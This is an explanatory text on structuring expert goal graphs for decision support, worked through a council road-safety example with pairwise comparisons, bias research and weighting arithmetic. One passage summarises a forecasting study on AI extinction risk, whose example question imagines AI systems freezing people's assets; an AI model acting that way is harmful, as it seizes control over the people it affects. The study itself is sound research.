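If the panel applied the second half of the question literally, it would never stop, because almost anything can be broken down further. Rebuilding a junction as a roundabout, for example, involves a survey, a design, a contract and several months of roadworks. The council gains nothing from rating these separately, because none of them saves lives until the roundabout is finished. The definition of a project provides a more practical test. Tsyganok and Minas have the panel stop once it can estimate a sub-goal's cost and duration.

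Dodonov and colleagues also want the projects to be on the same level of the graph. A project's effect on the main goal shrinks with every level between them, because the software multiplies the coefficients along the path. A project with a coefficient of 0.3 counts for 0.3 if it is directly below the main goal, but only 0.15 if it is below a sub-goal with a coefficient of 0.5.

This is right if the extra level reflects how the project works, but a distortion if one panel simply kept splitting for longer than another. But the advice can conflict with the stopping test. If the council can act directly on one of the top-level sub-goals, the knowledge engineer must either leave that project higher than the rest or invent an intermediate level for it. It seems better to leave the project where it is and ask the panel to check its rating than to add a meaningless level.

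The amount of work is another reason to stop early. If every goal has five sub-goals and the projects are on the third level below the main goal, the panel has to break down 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 goals to reach 125 projects. With seven sub-goals per goal, it has to break down 57 goals to reach 343 projects. Few organisations can keep a panel of specialists together for that long, so most need several panels working at once or a much smaller graph.

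### Sub-goals that exclude each other

Before the panel estimates any coefficients, the knowledge engineer has to record which sub-goals are incompatible. Suppose that the round on safer junctions has left four projects:

- a roundabout at the station junction
- traffic lights at the station junction
- speed cameras at junctions
- brighter lighting at junctions

Checking every pair of m sub-goals takes m(m − 1)/2 questions, so these four require six. Only the roundabout and the traffic lights exclude each other. This gives two compatibility groups, one with the roundabout, cameras and lighting, and the other with the traffic lights, cameras and lighting. Cameras and lighting belong to both groups and can have a different coefficient in each. To calculate how far the council has achieved safer junctions, the software evaluates both groups and keeps the higher result.

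Checking every pair of nine sub-goals for compatibility would take 36 questions, nearly all with an obvious answer. Dodonov and colleagues advise against asking experts such repetitive questions. In the 2026 version, the knowledge engineer looks for incompatible pairs while sorting the wordings. A compromise would be to show the experts the whole list once and ask them to mark any two items that could not both happen. This would take one question instead of 36 and still use the highway engineer's knowledge of what fits at a junction.

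Tsyganok and Minas note that incompatible sub-goals are fairly rare, and that a second group is worth having only if nobody can tell in advance which option would contribute more. If the highway engineer already knows that a roundabout won't fit at the station junction, the panel can leave it out. This limits the number of groups, which doubles with each additional pair of alternatives if the pairs have no member in common. Three junctions with two possible designs each would produce eight groups.

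Checking pairs also misses conflicts among three or more items. A street might be wide enough for any two of a bus lane, a cycle lane and a row of parked cars, but not for all three. Every pair would pass, so the model would put all three in one group. To catch this, the knowledge engineer can read through each finished group and ask whether all its items could happen at once.

### Joining the pieces into one graph

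The analytic hierarchy process also splits a goal from the top down, and Tsyganok and Minas describe their procedure as the same up to this point. The result so far is a tree. It becomes a network only if someone notices that a factor in one branch also affects a goal in another.

In the existing version of Consensus-2, the experts can do this themselves by picking from the list of goals already in the graph. Dodonov and colleagues recommended such a list in 2017 because it makes the task easier. Tsyganok and Minas now propose hiding it, so that each expert answers independently and has nothing on the screen except what the current question requires. They call the result an elementary expert decomposition, meaning one goal together with the sub-goals that one expert named for it. The system stores each of these and assembles the graph from them:

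1. The knowledge engineer merges the experts' separate lists for a goal, and the panel votes on them as before.
2. If some sub-goals are incompatible, the system stores each compatibility group as a separate way of breaking down the goal.
3. The knowledge engineer compares the new sub-goals with every goal already in the graph and joins those that mean the same.

The last step creates the cross-links. Suppose the panel on lower speeds has proposed "cameras at junctions" and the panel on safer junctions has proposed "speed cameras at crossroads". Neither panel has seen the other's list. The knowledge engineer joins the two items into one project with two arrows. If the engineer misses the match, the graph will contain two camera projects, each with only part of the credit, and the council might budget for the same cameras twice. Hiding the list makes the experts more independent, but it relies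 more on one person, who may not know the field well enough to recognise when two technical terms mean the same thing.

Tsyganok and Minas also describe a pass through the graph from the bottom up. The knowledge engineer first adds any possible actions that the panels did not reach from above, as points without arrows. The modellers then work upwards from the lowest level and add the influences they missed on the way down. Suppose the council is already planning brighter street lighting. An expert thinking about how to make junctions safer may well suggest lighting, but one thinking about driving speeds probably won't. If the question is what street lighting affects, however, someone may point out that people tend to drive faster on roads they can see clearly. That would add a negative arrow from lighting to "lower speeds".

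The proposal also extends the anonymity that already keeps a dominant member from swaying the rest. While entering their lists, experts do not learn who else is in the group or how large it is. Afterwards, the organiser sees the wordings and estimates without names, and neither the organiser nor the experts see anyone's competence score. Tsyganok and Minas present these safeguards as a lesson from trial use of Consensus-2, but give no figures comparing panels with and without them.

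The brainstorming experiments offer only partial support. They show a clear benefit from letting people work at the same time, but the participants were fellow students, with no senior colleague to defer to. Anonymity probably matters more on a panel where the police officer outranks everyone else.

Keeping each expert's list also lets the council reopen a decision. Tsyganok and Minas point out that a panel with different members could vote on the same lists and reach a different breakdown. If two more emergency doctors join the road panel, they can still vote on "faster ambulances."

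## Checking that the sub-goals are measurable, complete and distinct

A list of sub-goals can pass the panel's vote and still have faults. The council may have no way to measure whether junctions have become safer, an important factor may be missing, or two items may describe the same effect. The best time to look for these faults is before the panel estimates any impacts, because every later correction changes the set of items the experts have to compare.

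### Finding a measure

Decision analysts call the measure attached to a goal an attribute. In *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, Franco and Montibeller (2010) classify attributes in two ways. A direct attribute measures the goal itself, while a proxy measures something associated with it. A natural attribute is in general use and means the same to everyone, whereas an analyst creates a constructed attribute for one case.

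One example is the choice of a factory site in Brazil. Logistics costs had a natural measure, US dollars. For skilled labour, the analysts constructed a scale with a description of each level, from a wide supply of people with experience in similar plants to having to train every new employee. For planning permission, they used a proxy, the number of months to process the application.

Franco and Montibeller usually prefer direct attributes to proxies and natural attributes to constructed ones. If a goal has no direct attribute, they suggest splitting it, within reason, into parts that have one. People tend to give proxies far too much weight, according to *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987). A panel that measured "safer junctions" by the number of junctions rebuilt might come to value rebuilding for its own sake, even if just as many people were getting hurt.

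For the road example, a better measure would be the number of people killed or seriously injured within 20 metres of a junction per year, according to police crash records, averaged over the fourth and fifth years of the plan. This gives the sub-goal a unit, a date and a data source. Keeney and Gregory (2005) complain in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* that analysts usually put too little thought into choosing measures, and propose five tests for them.

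| Test | What it requires | The junction measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A clear link between a level of the measure and what happened | The council has to define "seriously injured" |
| Comprehensive | Coverage of all the consequences that could occur | Casualties could rise as well as fall |
| Direct | A description of the consequences themselves | Casualties pass, but "junctions rebuilt" would fail |
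| Operational | Data that someone can obtain, and a basis for trade-offs | Police records exist, but miss crashes that nobody reports |
| Understandable | A meaning that the group can grasp and explain to others | A count of people passes, but a weighted injury index might not |

The measure includes serious injuries because deaths at junctions are too rare to show a trend. If 12 of the city's 40 road deaths happen at junctions, chance alone would typically move the yearly count by three or four (the square root of 12, if the crashes are independent), so it could easily explain a fall from 12 to 9. With 100 people killed or seriously injured, chance would typically move the count by about 10, so a fall to 60 would be hard to explain by chance. Including injuries does make the measure slightly less direct, since the main goal is about deaths.

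The council also has to decide which counts correspond to 0 and 1 on the model's scale. If today's count of 100 casualties is 0 and 60 is 1, a rise to 110 would still score 0, because the scale has nothing lower. Setting 0 at 120 would leave room for the count to rise, and today's count would score about 0.33. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes, so the panel needs to know these end points before it estimates impacts.

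A measure can improve without any progress towards the goal behind it. Tsyganok and colleagues advise against a main goal such as becoming the top seller in a region, partly because a firm can achieve it by undermining its competitors. Similarly, casualties at junctions would fall if pedestrians became too frightened to cross. The council could detect this by also counting pedestrians.

Rauscher, Lloyd and colleagues (2000), in *A practical decision-analysis process for forest ecosystem management*, ask planners in US national forests to end every branch of a goal hierarchy with a "desired future condition", a statement containing one variable that someone can observe. They add that planners can usually define the same goal in several ways, with no test for deciding in advance which is better, so planners should write down why they chose one. Written reasons would also help the road council,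 especially if the measure later shows no progress and somebody proposes a new one.

### Goals without a number

In the Kyiv model, a goal can be quantitative or qualitative, depending on what people know about how to assess it. "Residents trust the traffic police" is qualitative, but the knowledge engineer can still construct a scale for it. The lowest level might be that most residents would not report a dangerous driver, and the highest that most would report one and expect the police to act. Experts can agree on described levels like these more definitely than on a number like 0.4 alone.

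For a quantitative goal, figures can replace the panel's estimate. If the highway engineer has good evidence that safer junctions would prevent 6 of the 20 deaths the council needs to prevent, the impact is 6/20, or 0.3, before the software rescales the group. This calculation needs a common unit, which is a reason to measure junctions in deaths. The council could use deaths to calculate the impact, and deaths and serious injuries together to track progress.

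### Proportional and threshold goals

The panel next settles how partial progress counts. Besides threshold goals, Tsyganok and colleagues describe linear goals, where any progress affects the goals above. Lowering driving speeds is a roughly linear goal, since even a small reduction prevents some deaths. Night buses might have a threshold, because if only a few routes run, people who want to get home late cannot rely on the bus and will still drive.

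Thresholds make the result much more sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose a night bus goal has a coefficient of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6, and counts in proportion to its degree of achievement once it has passed the threshold. At 0.55 it adds nothing to the goal above, but at 0.65 it adds 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.2. For a linear goal, the same difference would change the result by only 0.03. Few panels could tell 0.55 from 0.65 on a scale of described levels, so the knowledge engineer should try several thresholds to see whether the ranking of projects changes.

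Projects also have a funding threshold. In the Kyiv model, each project has a minimum budget, below which nobody can carry it out, and a maximum that pays for all of it. For example, a roundabout can't be built for half its price, but a camera programme with half its funding may still buy half the cameras.

### Indicators for a distant outcome

The council can count casualties every year, but some outcomes are so distant or so final that planners cannot wait to measure them and need earlier signs. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, developed a way of finding such signs and tried it on the risk of human extinction from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree is a simple diagram of events, each of which makes a later outcome more or less likely. Here,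 the outcome was the world's population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

1. **Interviews.** The researchers spoke for about an hour each with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually at three successive dates. They then gave a new probability for the case that each event happened. The researchers offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.
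2. **Question writing.** A team that included the interviewers turned the ideas into 75 questions that would have a clear answer. They tried to keep the original meaning, and adjusted thresholds where one answer was almost certain. For instance, a worry about AI taking away people's power became a list of events, one of which was AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.
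3. **Scoring.** Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, meaning how much the forecaster expected the answer to change his or her estimate.

Suppose, for example, that an expert thinks the council has a 40% chance of halving road deaths, and that there is a 50% chance average speeds will fall by 5 km/h within two years. If speeds do fall that much, the expert's estimate for halving deaths rises to 60%, and if they don't, it drops to 20%. The estimate moves by 20 percentage points either way, so the expected change is 20 points. A good indicator has to be uncertain as well as informative. A total ban on private cars might raise the estimate to 95%, but if the ban has only a 1% chance of happening, the expected change is about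 one point.

The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not significant.

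This was a fairly easy comparison to win, because forecasting platforms do not select questions for what they reveal about extinction. Even the best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffective response, would resolve only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because there were only eight forecasters and some of their answers took a minute or less.

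The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions start to resolve in 2030. The scores depend on who the forecasters are, too. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm from AI, while the specialists also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning it (getting it to act as intended). The specialists were mostly worried about extinction and the superforecasters mostly sceptical, so the study cannot separate the effects of expertise from those of opinion.

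A Kyiv panel can usefully ask what an expert would conclude from each possible reading of a measure. If the police officer would give the same forecast whether or not the number of speeding fines rises, the council needn't track fines. But an informative indicator is not always a sub-goal, because the interviewers did not require the events in a conditional tree to cause the outcome. A fall in insurance claims might be an excellent early sign that roads are safer, but persuading insurers to reject claims would not make the roads any safer. The panel can use insurance claims as a measure, but should not give them an arrow in the goal graph.

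### What people leave off their lists

A panel can have a list of measurable sub-goals that still leaves out important ones. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how completely people can list what matters to them in a decision. Business students wrote down their objectives for choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and matched the ticked items to their own lists.

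| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, executives | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are averages per person. In all three studies, people left out more than half of the objectives that they later called relevant. Many of the omitted objectives were important. Among the executives, who ranked their objectives a week later, 35% had not listed the one they ranked first.

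The internship study gives some reason to think that people don't tick just anything plausible on a long list. Its participants had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, and later rated every relevant objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had missed averaged 6.8, against 7.4 for those they had listed. An objective that the researchers had added as a check averaged only 2.9. Bond and colleagues did not test whether people with fuller lists make better decisions, though the omissions seem unlikely to help.

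The same paper describes a case closer to a panel of experts, in which Keeney interviewed 12 executives of a new software company, Seagate Software, in 1995 about what the company should achieve. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and other groups, and the executives could correct their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed that it described what the company wanted. On average, each had named 14 of the 39 (36%), and only one had named more than half.

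Based on the published results, four of these executives, picked at random, would together have named about 31 of the 39 objectives on average. That is far more than 14, but it still misses a fifth of the list. The list itself includes only objectives that the 12 executives thought of, and three of those came from one person each. A road panel with four members can expect at least similar gaps, particularly if each member knows a different field.

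### Missing branches

The panel has to list causes rather than objectives, which are things people want. The evidence on causes comes from fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) showed people different versions of these trees and found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing.

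If someone removes a branch from a fault tree, its probability should move to the "all other causes" branch, since the system can still fail in that way. In later experiments, Russo and Kolzow (1994), *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that only part of it does. They tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause no longer shown on the tree doesn't come to mind easily. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to sometimes made the problem worse.

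The goal graph has no branch for other causes. As with factors that the 10% rule removes, the remaining sub-goals are credited with the influence of any that are missing, and the result doesn't show the omission. The knowledge engineer could temporarily add "everything else" as an item and ask the panel for its share. The fault-tree results suggest that the panel's answer will be too low, so a small share wouldn't prove that the list is complete. But if the panel gives "everything else" 25%, something important is probably missing, and the panel should go back to listing sub-goals.

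### Getting a fuller list

Simply asking the experts to look again won't achieve much. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 business students for their objectives in choosing an internship, and the students listed 6.4 on average. The researchers then asked each student for more, using one of six requests. In five of these, they first told the students that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at the first attempt, and that most can add more with a little thought.

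| Request | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed (no explanation) | 0.55 |
| Explanation, then add any | 2.77 |
| Explanation, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Explanation, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Explanation, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Explanation, then add any, with four categories as prompts | 3.56 |

Only a fifth of the students who got the plain request added any objectives, apparently because most thought they had finished. The students rated the added objectives about as important as their first ones, so the higher targets produced more than padding. Bond and colleagues recommend asking people to roughly double their first list.

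Part of the problem is narrow thinking. When the researchers sorted the objectives from their earlier studies into four categories, they found that people had listed more than expected in their best category and far fewer in their worst. In one study, people listed 0.6 objectives in their worst category, where an even spread would have given 1.4. Showing people category headings had mixed results. Students who saw the headings from the start listed more items (12.7 against 9.2), but they missed as many of the relevant objectives on the master list as students who had no help. Their extra items were more specific and did not cover a wider range of objectives.

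Students who saw four sample objectives missed more relevant ones (10.8) than students who saw none (7.9), probably because the examples kept their attention on similar items. This supports Tsyganok and Minas's proposal to hide the existing goals while experts write their lists, and it counts against giving a panel a few example sub-goals at the start.

For the road panel, the knowledge engineer could first ask each expert to list sub-goals alone. The engineer would then explain how much people usually leave out and ask each expert to double their list. The engineer should show headings such as road users, vehicles, streets, enforcement and medical care only after this second round. This will produce more items than the 10% rule allows, but the experts can vote out weak items later, and they can't vote for items that were never listed. Finding more causes of road deaths may be harder than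 finding more reasons for liking an internship, so the experts could reasonably stop before doubling their lists.

### Counting the same effect twice

Longer lists of sub-goals overlap more. Franco and Montibeller require that no two objectives measure the same concern, because that concern would then count twice in the total.

Suppose the panel gives lower speeds, safer junctions and more night traffic raw scores of 5, 3 and −2. Dividing each by the sum of the absolute scores, 10, gives coefficients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. Someone then adds "fewer drivers over the limit", and the panel, judging it separately, also gives it a 5. The absolute scores now add up to 15, so each of the two speed items gets 0.33. Speed's share of the total influence has risen from half to two thirds, and that of junctions has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

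Overlap is harder to notice when one item works through another than when two items have similar wording. In the example, speed cameras at junctions have arrows to both "lower speeds" and "safer junctions". Both arrows are correct if the cameras do two separate things, such as slowing traffic across the city and stopping drivers from running red lights. If the cameras make junctions safer only by slowing cars down, the model counts the same effect twice. The knowledge engineer can ask the highway engineer whether the cameras would still make junctions safer if speeds stayed the same. If the answer is no, the knowledge engineer should remove the arrow to "safer junctions".

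The same question helps with sub-goals on the same level. Having fewer drivers over the limit would save few lives if nobody drove slower, so that sub-goal belongs under "lower speeds", as one way to achieve it.

Two distinct sub-goals can also depend on each other. A safer junction layout, for example, probably saves fewer lives where traffic is already slow. Franco and Montibeller note that a simple formula for combining scores is appropriate only if people can judge performance on one objective without knowing how the others perform. If they can't, the analyst can restructure the objectives. The council could, for instance, separate junctions on fast roads from those on slow ones.

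### How splitting a branch changes its weight

Even when sub-goals don't overlap, the way a panel divides a topic affects how important the topic seems. If a panel gives "safer junctions" 30% of the total weight, three sub-goals that together cover the same topic should also get 30% combined. In experiments they usually get more, which researchers call the splitting bias.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes in trees that described three objectives with three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think spelling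 out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

Fischhoff and colleagues had found something similar in fault trees. People judged a branch more important when it was split into two separate branches, but adding detail within branches had only small effects. Both sets of results make sense if the bias is strongest when people put numbers on the pieces themselves. If so, it is fairly safe to break "safer junctions" down on the next level, but not to replace it with three items on the same level.

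One explanation is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a model on this idea. A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. In it, each stated weight lies halfway between an equal share and the expert's real opinion. This example leaves out the sub-goal for signs and takes the real opinions to be 0.5 for speeds, 0.3 for junctions and 0.2 for night traffic.

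| Item | Real opinion | Stated, junctions as one item | Stated, junctions as three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speeds | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Safer junctions (total) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Night traffic | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

With three items in the group, an equal share is 0.33, so junctions get (0.33 + 0.30)/2, or 0.32. With five items, an equal share is 0.20, so each of the three junction items gets (0.20 + 0.10)/2, or 0.15. Together the junction items get 0.45, which is now more than speeds get.

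Moving an item up a level has a similar effect. Suppose better lighting is one of three equally detailed items under "safer junctions" and has 40% of the influence on junctions. Its true share of influence on the main goal is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. An expert who again states weights halfway between the true share and an equal split would give 0.32 for junctions and 0.37 for lighting within junctions, which multiply to about 0.12. If the panel instead places lighting directly below the main goal, as one of four items, the expert would state (0.25 + 0.12)/2, or 0.185. The move alone raises lighting's stated weight by more than half. Someone who always divided the weight equally would give lighting 0.11 in the lower position and 0.25 in the higher one.

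It is less certain that individual experts behave like this. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that the earlier experiments averaged weights over large groups, and that averages tend towards equal weights whatever the individuals do. An apparent bias in the average therefore does not show that any one person has it. This is only partly reassuring for the council, because the model uses the panel's combined estimate. But it means the knowledge engineer should not use a formula to correct an expert's answers unless those answers show the bias.

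An easier safeguard is to keep the items on each level about equally broad. "Safer junctions" and "lower speeds" can share a level, but "better lighting" should go below one of them. This sometimes conflicts with the earlier advice to leave a project high in the graph if the council can act on it directly, so such projects need an extra check. The knowledge engineer can ask half of the panel to compare the original three items and the other half to compare a version with junctions split up. If the total for junctions differs much between the halves, and the experts in each have similar backgrounds, the structure is probably influencing the answers. This comparison would mean little with a panel of four, so it would be more useful to show all the experts both versions and ask them which total they stand by.

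## Estimating the sign and size of each impact

Once the panel has agreed on its sub-goals, it estimates a sign, a coefficient and a delay for each arrow in the goal graph. It starts with the sign, because experts can compare the sizes of two impacts only if they agree on the direction of each.

### Asking about the sign

"Is night-time traffic good or bad for road safety?" is too vague a question. It leaves out how much the traffic grows and what happens to everything else. A better version compares two futures that differ in one respect:

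*Imagine the city in five years' time, once with the same night-time traffic as today and once with 20% more. Driving speeds and junctions are the same in both cases. With more traffic, would the yearly number of road deaths be higher, lower or about the same?*

This is safer than asking whether deaths would rise or fall from today's level. Deaths could fall for other reasons, such as better cars, even if the extra traffic causes additional deaths.

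Holding the other sub-goals equal can also settle disagreements. The police officer on the road panel suspected that more night traffic might save lives by slowing drivers down. That effect works through driving speeds, which the experts are asked to hold constant. The officer can agree that more traffic is harmful at a given speed and still believe that it lowers speeds. The graph can show both claims, with a negative arrow from night traffic to the main goal and a positive one to "lower driving speeds".

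Kyiv researchers differ on who should decide an impact's sign. Dodonov and colleagues have the group estimate it, although their advice against repetitive questions also applies to questions about signs. Tsyganok and colleagues left the sign to the knowledge engineer in 2022 and again in 2023, when they explained that the engineer sets the parameters whose values are clear and indisputable.

Most impacts probably have a clear sign. But the engineer has to judge which signs are beyond dispute, and usually knows less about roads than the panel does. A wrong sign produces an error twice the size of the impact. For example, if an impact is −0.143 and the model has +0.143, the error is 0.286.

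Leaving signs to the panel has its own risks. A graph with 31 goals and five sub-goals under each would need 155 sign questions, and experts who answer that many obvious questions will stop reading them closely. A vote can also hide a dispute, since the model has the same sign whether the panel voted three to two or five to nothing.

As a compromise, the engineer could fill in all the signs, show the panel each group of sub-goals, and ask each expert to mark privately any sign that looks wrong. The panel would then discuss only the marked arrows. The research that Richardson, Vennix and colleagues review in *Eliciting Group Knowledge for Model-Building* gives this some support. It suggests that groups are good at recognising and rejecting wrong suggestions, and that groups of five or fewer do best at evaluating information that members have exchanged.

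### Impacts that can go either way

Experts sometimes disagree about the sign of an impact because they have different cases in mind. The sign may depend on how much is done. Roadside warnings at the ten worst bends probably help, but if the council puts one at every bend, drivers may stop noticing them. The sign may also depend on the place. Street lighting helps people see at junctions but may encourage speeding on straight roads. In both cases the engineer can split the item in two and give each part its own arrow.

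Impacts that change sign over time are harder to deal with. A new roundabout might cause crashes in its first months, while drivers get used to it, and prevent them afterwards. In the Kyiv model, an arrow has a delay but no end date, so it cannot represent a harm that wears off. The engineer can ask for the sign at the end of the planning period and tell the council about the early harm separately.

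If the experts still disagree after specifying the level, place and time, they should run the model once with each sign and see whether the ranking of projects changes, rather than average their answers. Averaging +0.2 and −0.2, for example, gives zero, which nobody on the panel believes.

### Signs in related methods

Causal loop diagrams show how the parts of a system affect one another, usually giving the sign of each effect but not its size. A plus means that if the cause rises, the effect becomes higher than it would otherwise have been. A loop with an even number of minus signs amplifies a change, and one with an odd number counteracts it, so a single wrong sign can make a stable system look unstable.

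Fuzzy cognitive maps, which the engineer Bart Kosko introduced in 1986, combine the sign and strength of an impact in one number between −1 and 1. Experts answer one question per impact instead of two, but averaging their answers can more easily hide a disagreement about the sign.

In cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, experts estimate how one event would change the probability of another. If they think the council has a 40% chance of halving road deaths, but a 60% chance if speeds fall, the link is positive. Such a link can be a correlation without causation, as with the fall in insurance claims, so the engineer must check whether one event would cause the change in the other before copying a sign from a cross-impact table into a goal graph.

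Analysts can also take signs from documents. Richardson and colleagues describe Robert Axelrod's rules for finding causal claims in policy makers' writings, and report that two people who apply the rules separately produce very similar maps. This agreement is about what a writer claimed, and it gives little indication of how often experts would agree with the claim. The road council could measure expert agreement on its own panel by counting the signs that at least one expert marks as wrong.

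### Rewording the hindrances

Before the experts compare sizes, Tsyganok and colleagues' 2022 procedure replaces each harmful sub-goal with its logical negation. "More night-time traffic" becomes "no growth in night-time traffic". All three sub-goals now help, so for every pair the panel can judge which helps more and how many times more. The replacement also keeps the ratios positive, as the calculation requires, because a ratio between a helpful and a harmful sub-goal would be negative.

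The negation has to cover the same change as the original. If the sub-goal is 20% growth in traffic, its negation is no growth. An expert who imagines a 20% cut instead is judging a different change and will probably overestimate the impact.

The rewording does not affect how projects compare. Let d be the degree to which night traffic has grown, from 0 to 1, and w the size of its impact. The original sub-goal contributes −wd to the main goal, and the reworded one contributes w(1 − d) = w − wd. These contributions always differ by w, so a project that changes d has the same effect on the main goal under either wording. *Usage of Decision Support Systems for Conflicts Modelling during Information Operations Recognition* applies the same relationship in reverse by modelling a logical "not" as a negative influence. Once the experts have compared the sizes, the engineer restores the original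 wording and the minus sign.

### Using measured effects

A measured effect can replace the panel's estimate for one impact and also help the panel estimate the others. In the earlier example, safer junctions would prevent 6 of the 20 deaths the council needs to prevent. Suppose there are no figures for speeds or night traffic. If an expert thinks lower speeds have twice the impact of safer junctions, that implies lower speeds would prevent 12 deaths. If the same expert thinks night traffic has half the impact of safer junctions, in the opposite direction, that implies 3 extra deaths. The engineer should read these figures back to the expert, because an emergency doctor may find it much easier to judge whether 12 deaths is plausible than whether a ratio of 2 is.

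As fractions of the 20 deaths, the impacts are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 in size, which add up to 1.05. Dividing each by this total gives coefficients of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. These no longer show that lower speeds and safer junctions would together prevent 18 deaths, two short of the target even if night traffic doesn't grow.

Measurements can also mislead. To avoid the cost of expert estimates in a model of Brexit coverage, Dodonov and colleagues assumed that a topic's impact is proportional to the number of documents a search finds about it. The ratings ranged from 0.364 for immigration and refugees to 0.043 for unemployment. Document counts may be a fair measure of media attention, but they would be a poor way to rank causes of road deaths, since newspapers write more about one motorway pile-up than about months of ordinary speeding. In their 2023 paper, Tsyganok and colleagues object that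 language models' estimates of importance tend to reflect how often texts mention something instead of how important it is.

### Comparing two impacts at a time

Where there are no measurements, the experts compare impacts in pairs. One question could be: *Which would prevent more road deaths in the fifth year, lowering average speeds by 5 km/h or rebuilding the 12 most dangerous junctions? How much more?* They can answer on Saaty's scale from the analytic hierarchy process.

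| Number | Verbal answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equally important |
| 3 | Moderately more important |
| 5 | Strongly more important |
| 7 | Very strongly more important |
| 9 | Extremely more important |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | In between |

Dodonov and colleagues recommend showing experts only the words and letting the software convert them to numbers. Most people are more comfortable with words, but the conversion can distort what the expert meant. An expert who calls one impact "moderately" larger than another may be thinking of 1.5 times, while the software records 3. With two sub-goals, the coefficients would then be 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. If the goal is measured in a unit, such as deaths, the engineer can check the number with the expert.

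The Kyiv system also lets experts choose a different scale for each comparison. The expert says which impact is larger, chooses how many grades the scale has, and then picks a grade. The software converts the answers to common units. Dodonov and colleagues illustrate this with three invented experts who compare four ways of countering an information attack. Two of the experts each omit one comparison. In another comparison, one expert answers "less" on a scale with only two grades, and the software converts this to a ratio of 0.534. The number comes from the conversion rule, since the expert gave only a direction.

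The final weights in the Kyiv group's example are 0.446, 0.292, 0.174 and 0.088. The last is below the group's own 10% threshold, so the item with that weight should not be in the model.

### From comparisons to coefficients

Suppose two experts on the road panel compare lower speeds (A), safer junctions (B) and no growth in night traffic (C). Expert 1 judges A to have twice the impact of B, B twice that of C, and A four times that of C. Expert 2 gives ratios of 3, 2 and 3 for the same comparisons.

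The engineer enters each expert's answers in a pairwise comparison matrix. Each number is the impact of the row item divided by that of the column item, so if A to B is 2, B to A is 1/2. For each row, the software multiplies the n numbers and takes the nth root, which is the row's geometric mean. It then divides each mean by the sum of the means:

wᵢ = gᵢ / (g₁ + … + gₙ), where gᵢ = (aᵢ₁ × aᵢ₂ × … × aᵢₙ)^(1/n)

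| Expert | Item | A | B | C | Geometric mean | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.000 | 0.571 |
| 1 | B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.286 |
| 1 | C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.143 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.080 | 0.594 |
| 2 | B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.249 |
| 2 | C | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.157 |

For Expert 1's first row, for example, 1 × 2 × 4 = 8, and the cube root of 8 is 2. The three means add up to 3.5, and 2/3.5 is 0.571. The engineer then changes C back to "more night-time traffic" and restores its sign. This gives 0.571, 0.286 and −0.143 for Expert 1, and 0.594, 0.249 and −0.157 for Expert 2.

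A geometric mean suits ratios because it treats "twice as large" and "half as large" as equal steps in opposite directions. The geometric mean of 2 and 1/2 is 1, while their ordinary average is 1.25. Saaty's calculation uses the main eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the same weights when there are three items.

Expert 2's answers contradict each other, since two of the ratios (3 and 2) imply that the third is 6, but the expert said 3. The calculation spreads the contradiction evenly, so each of the three ratios in the final coefficients differs from the expert's answer by a factor of about 1.26.

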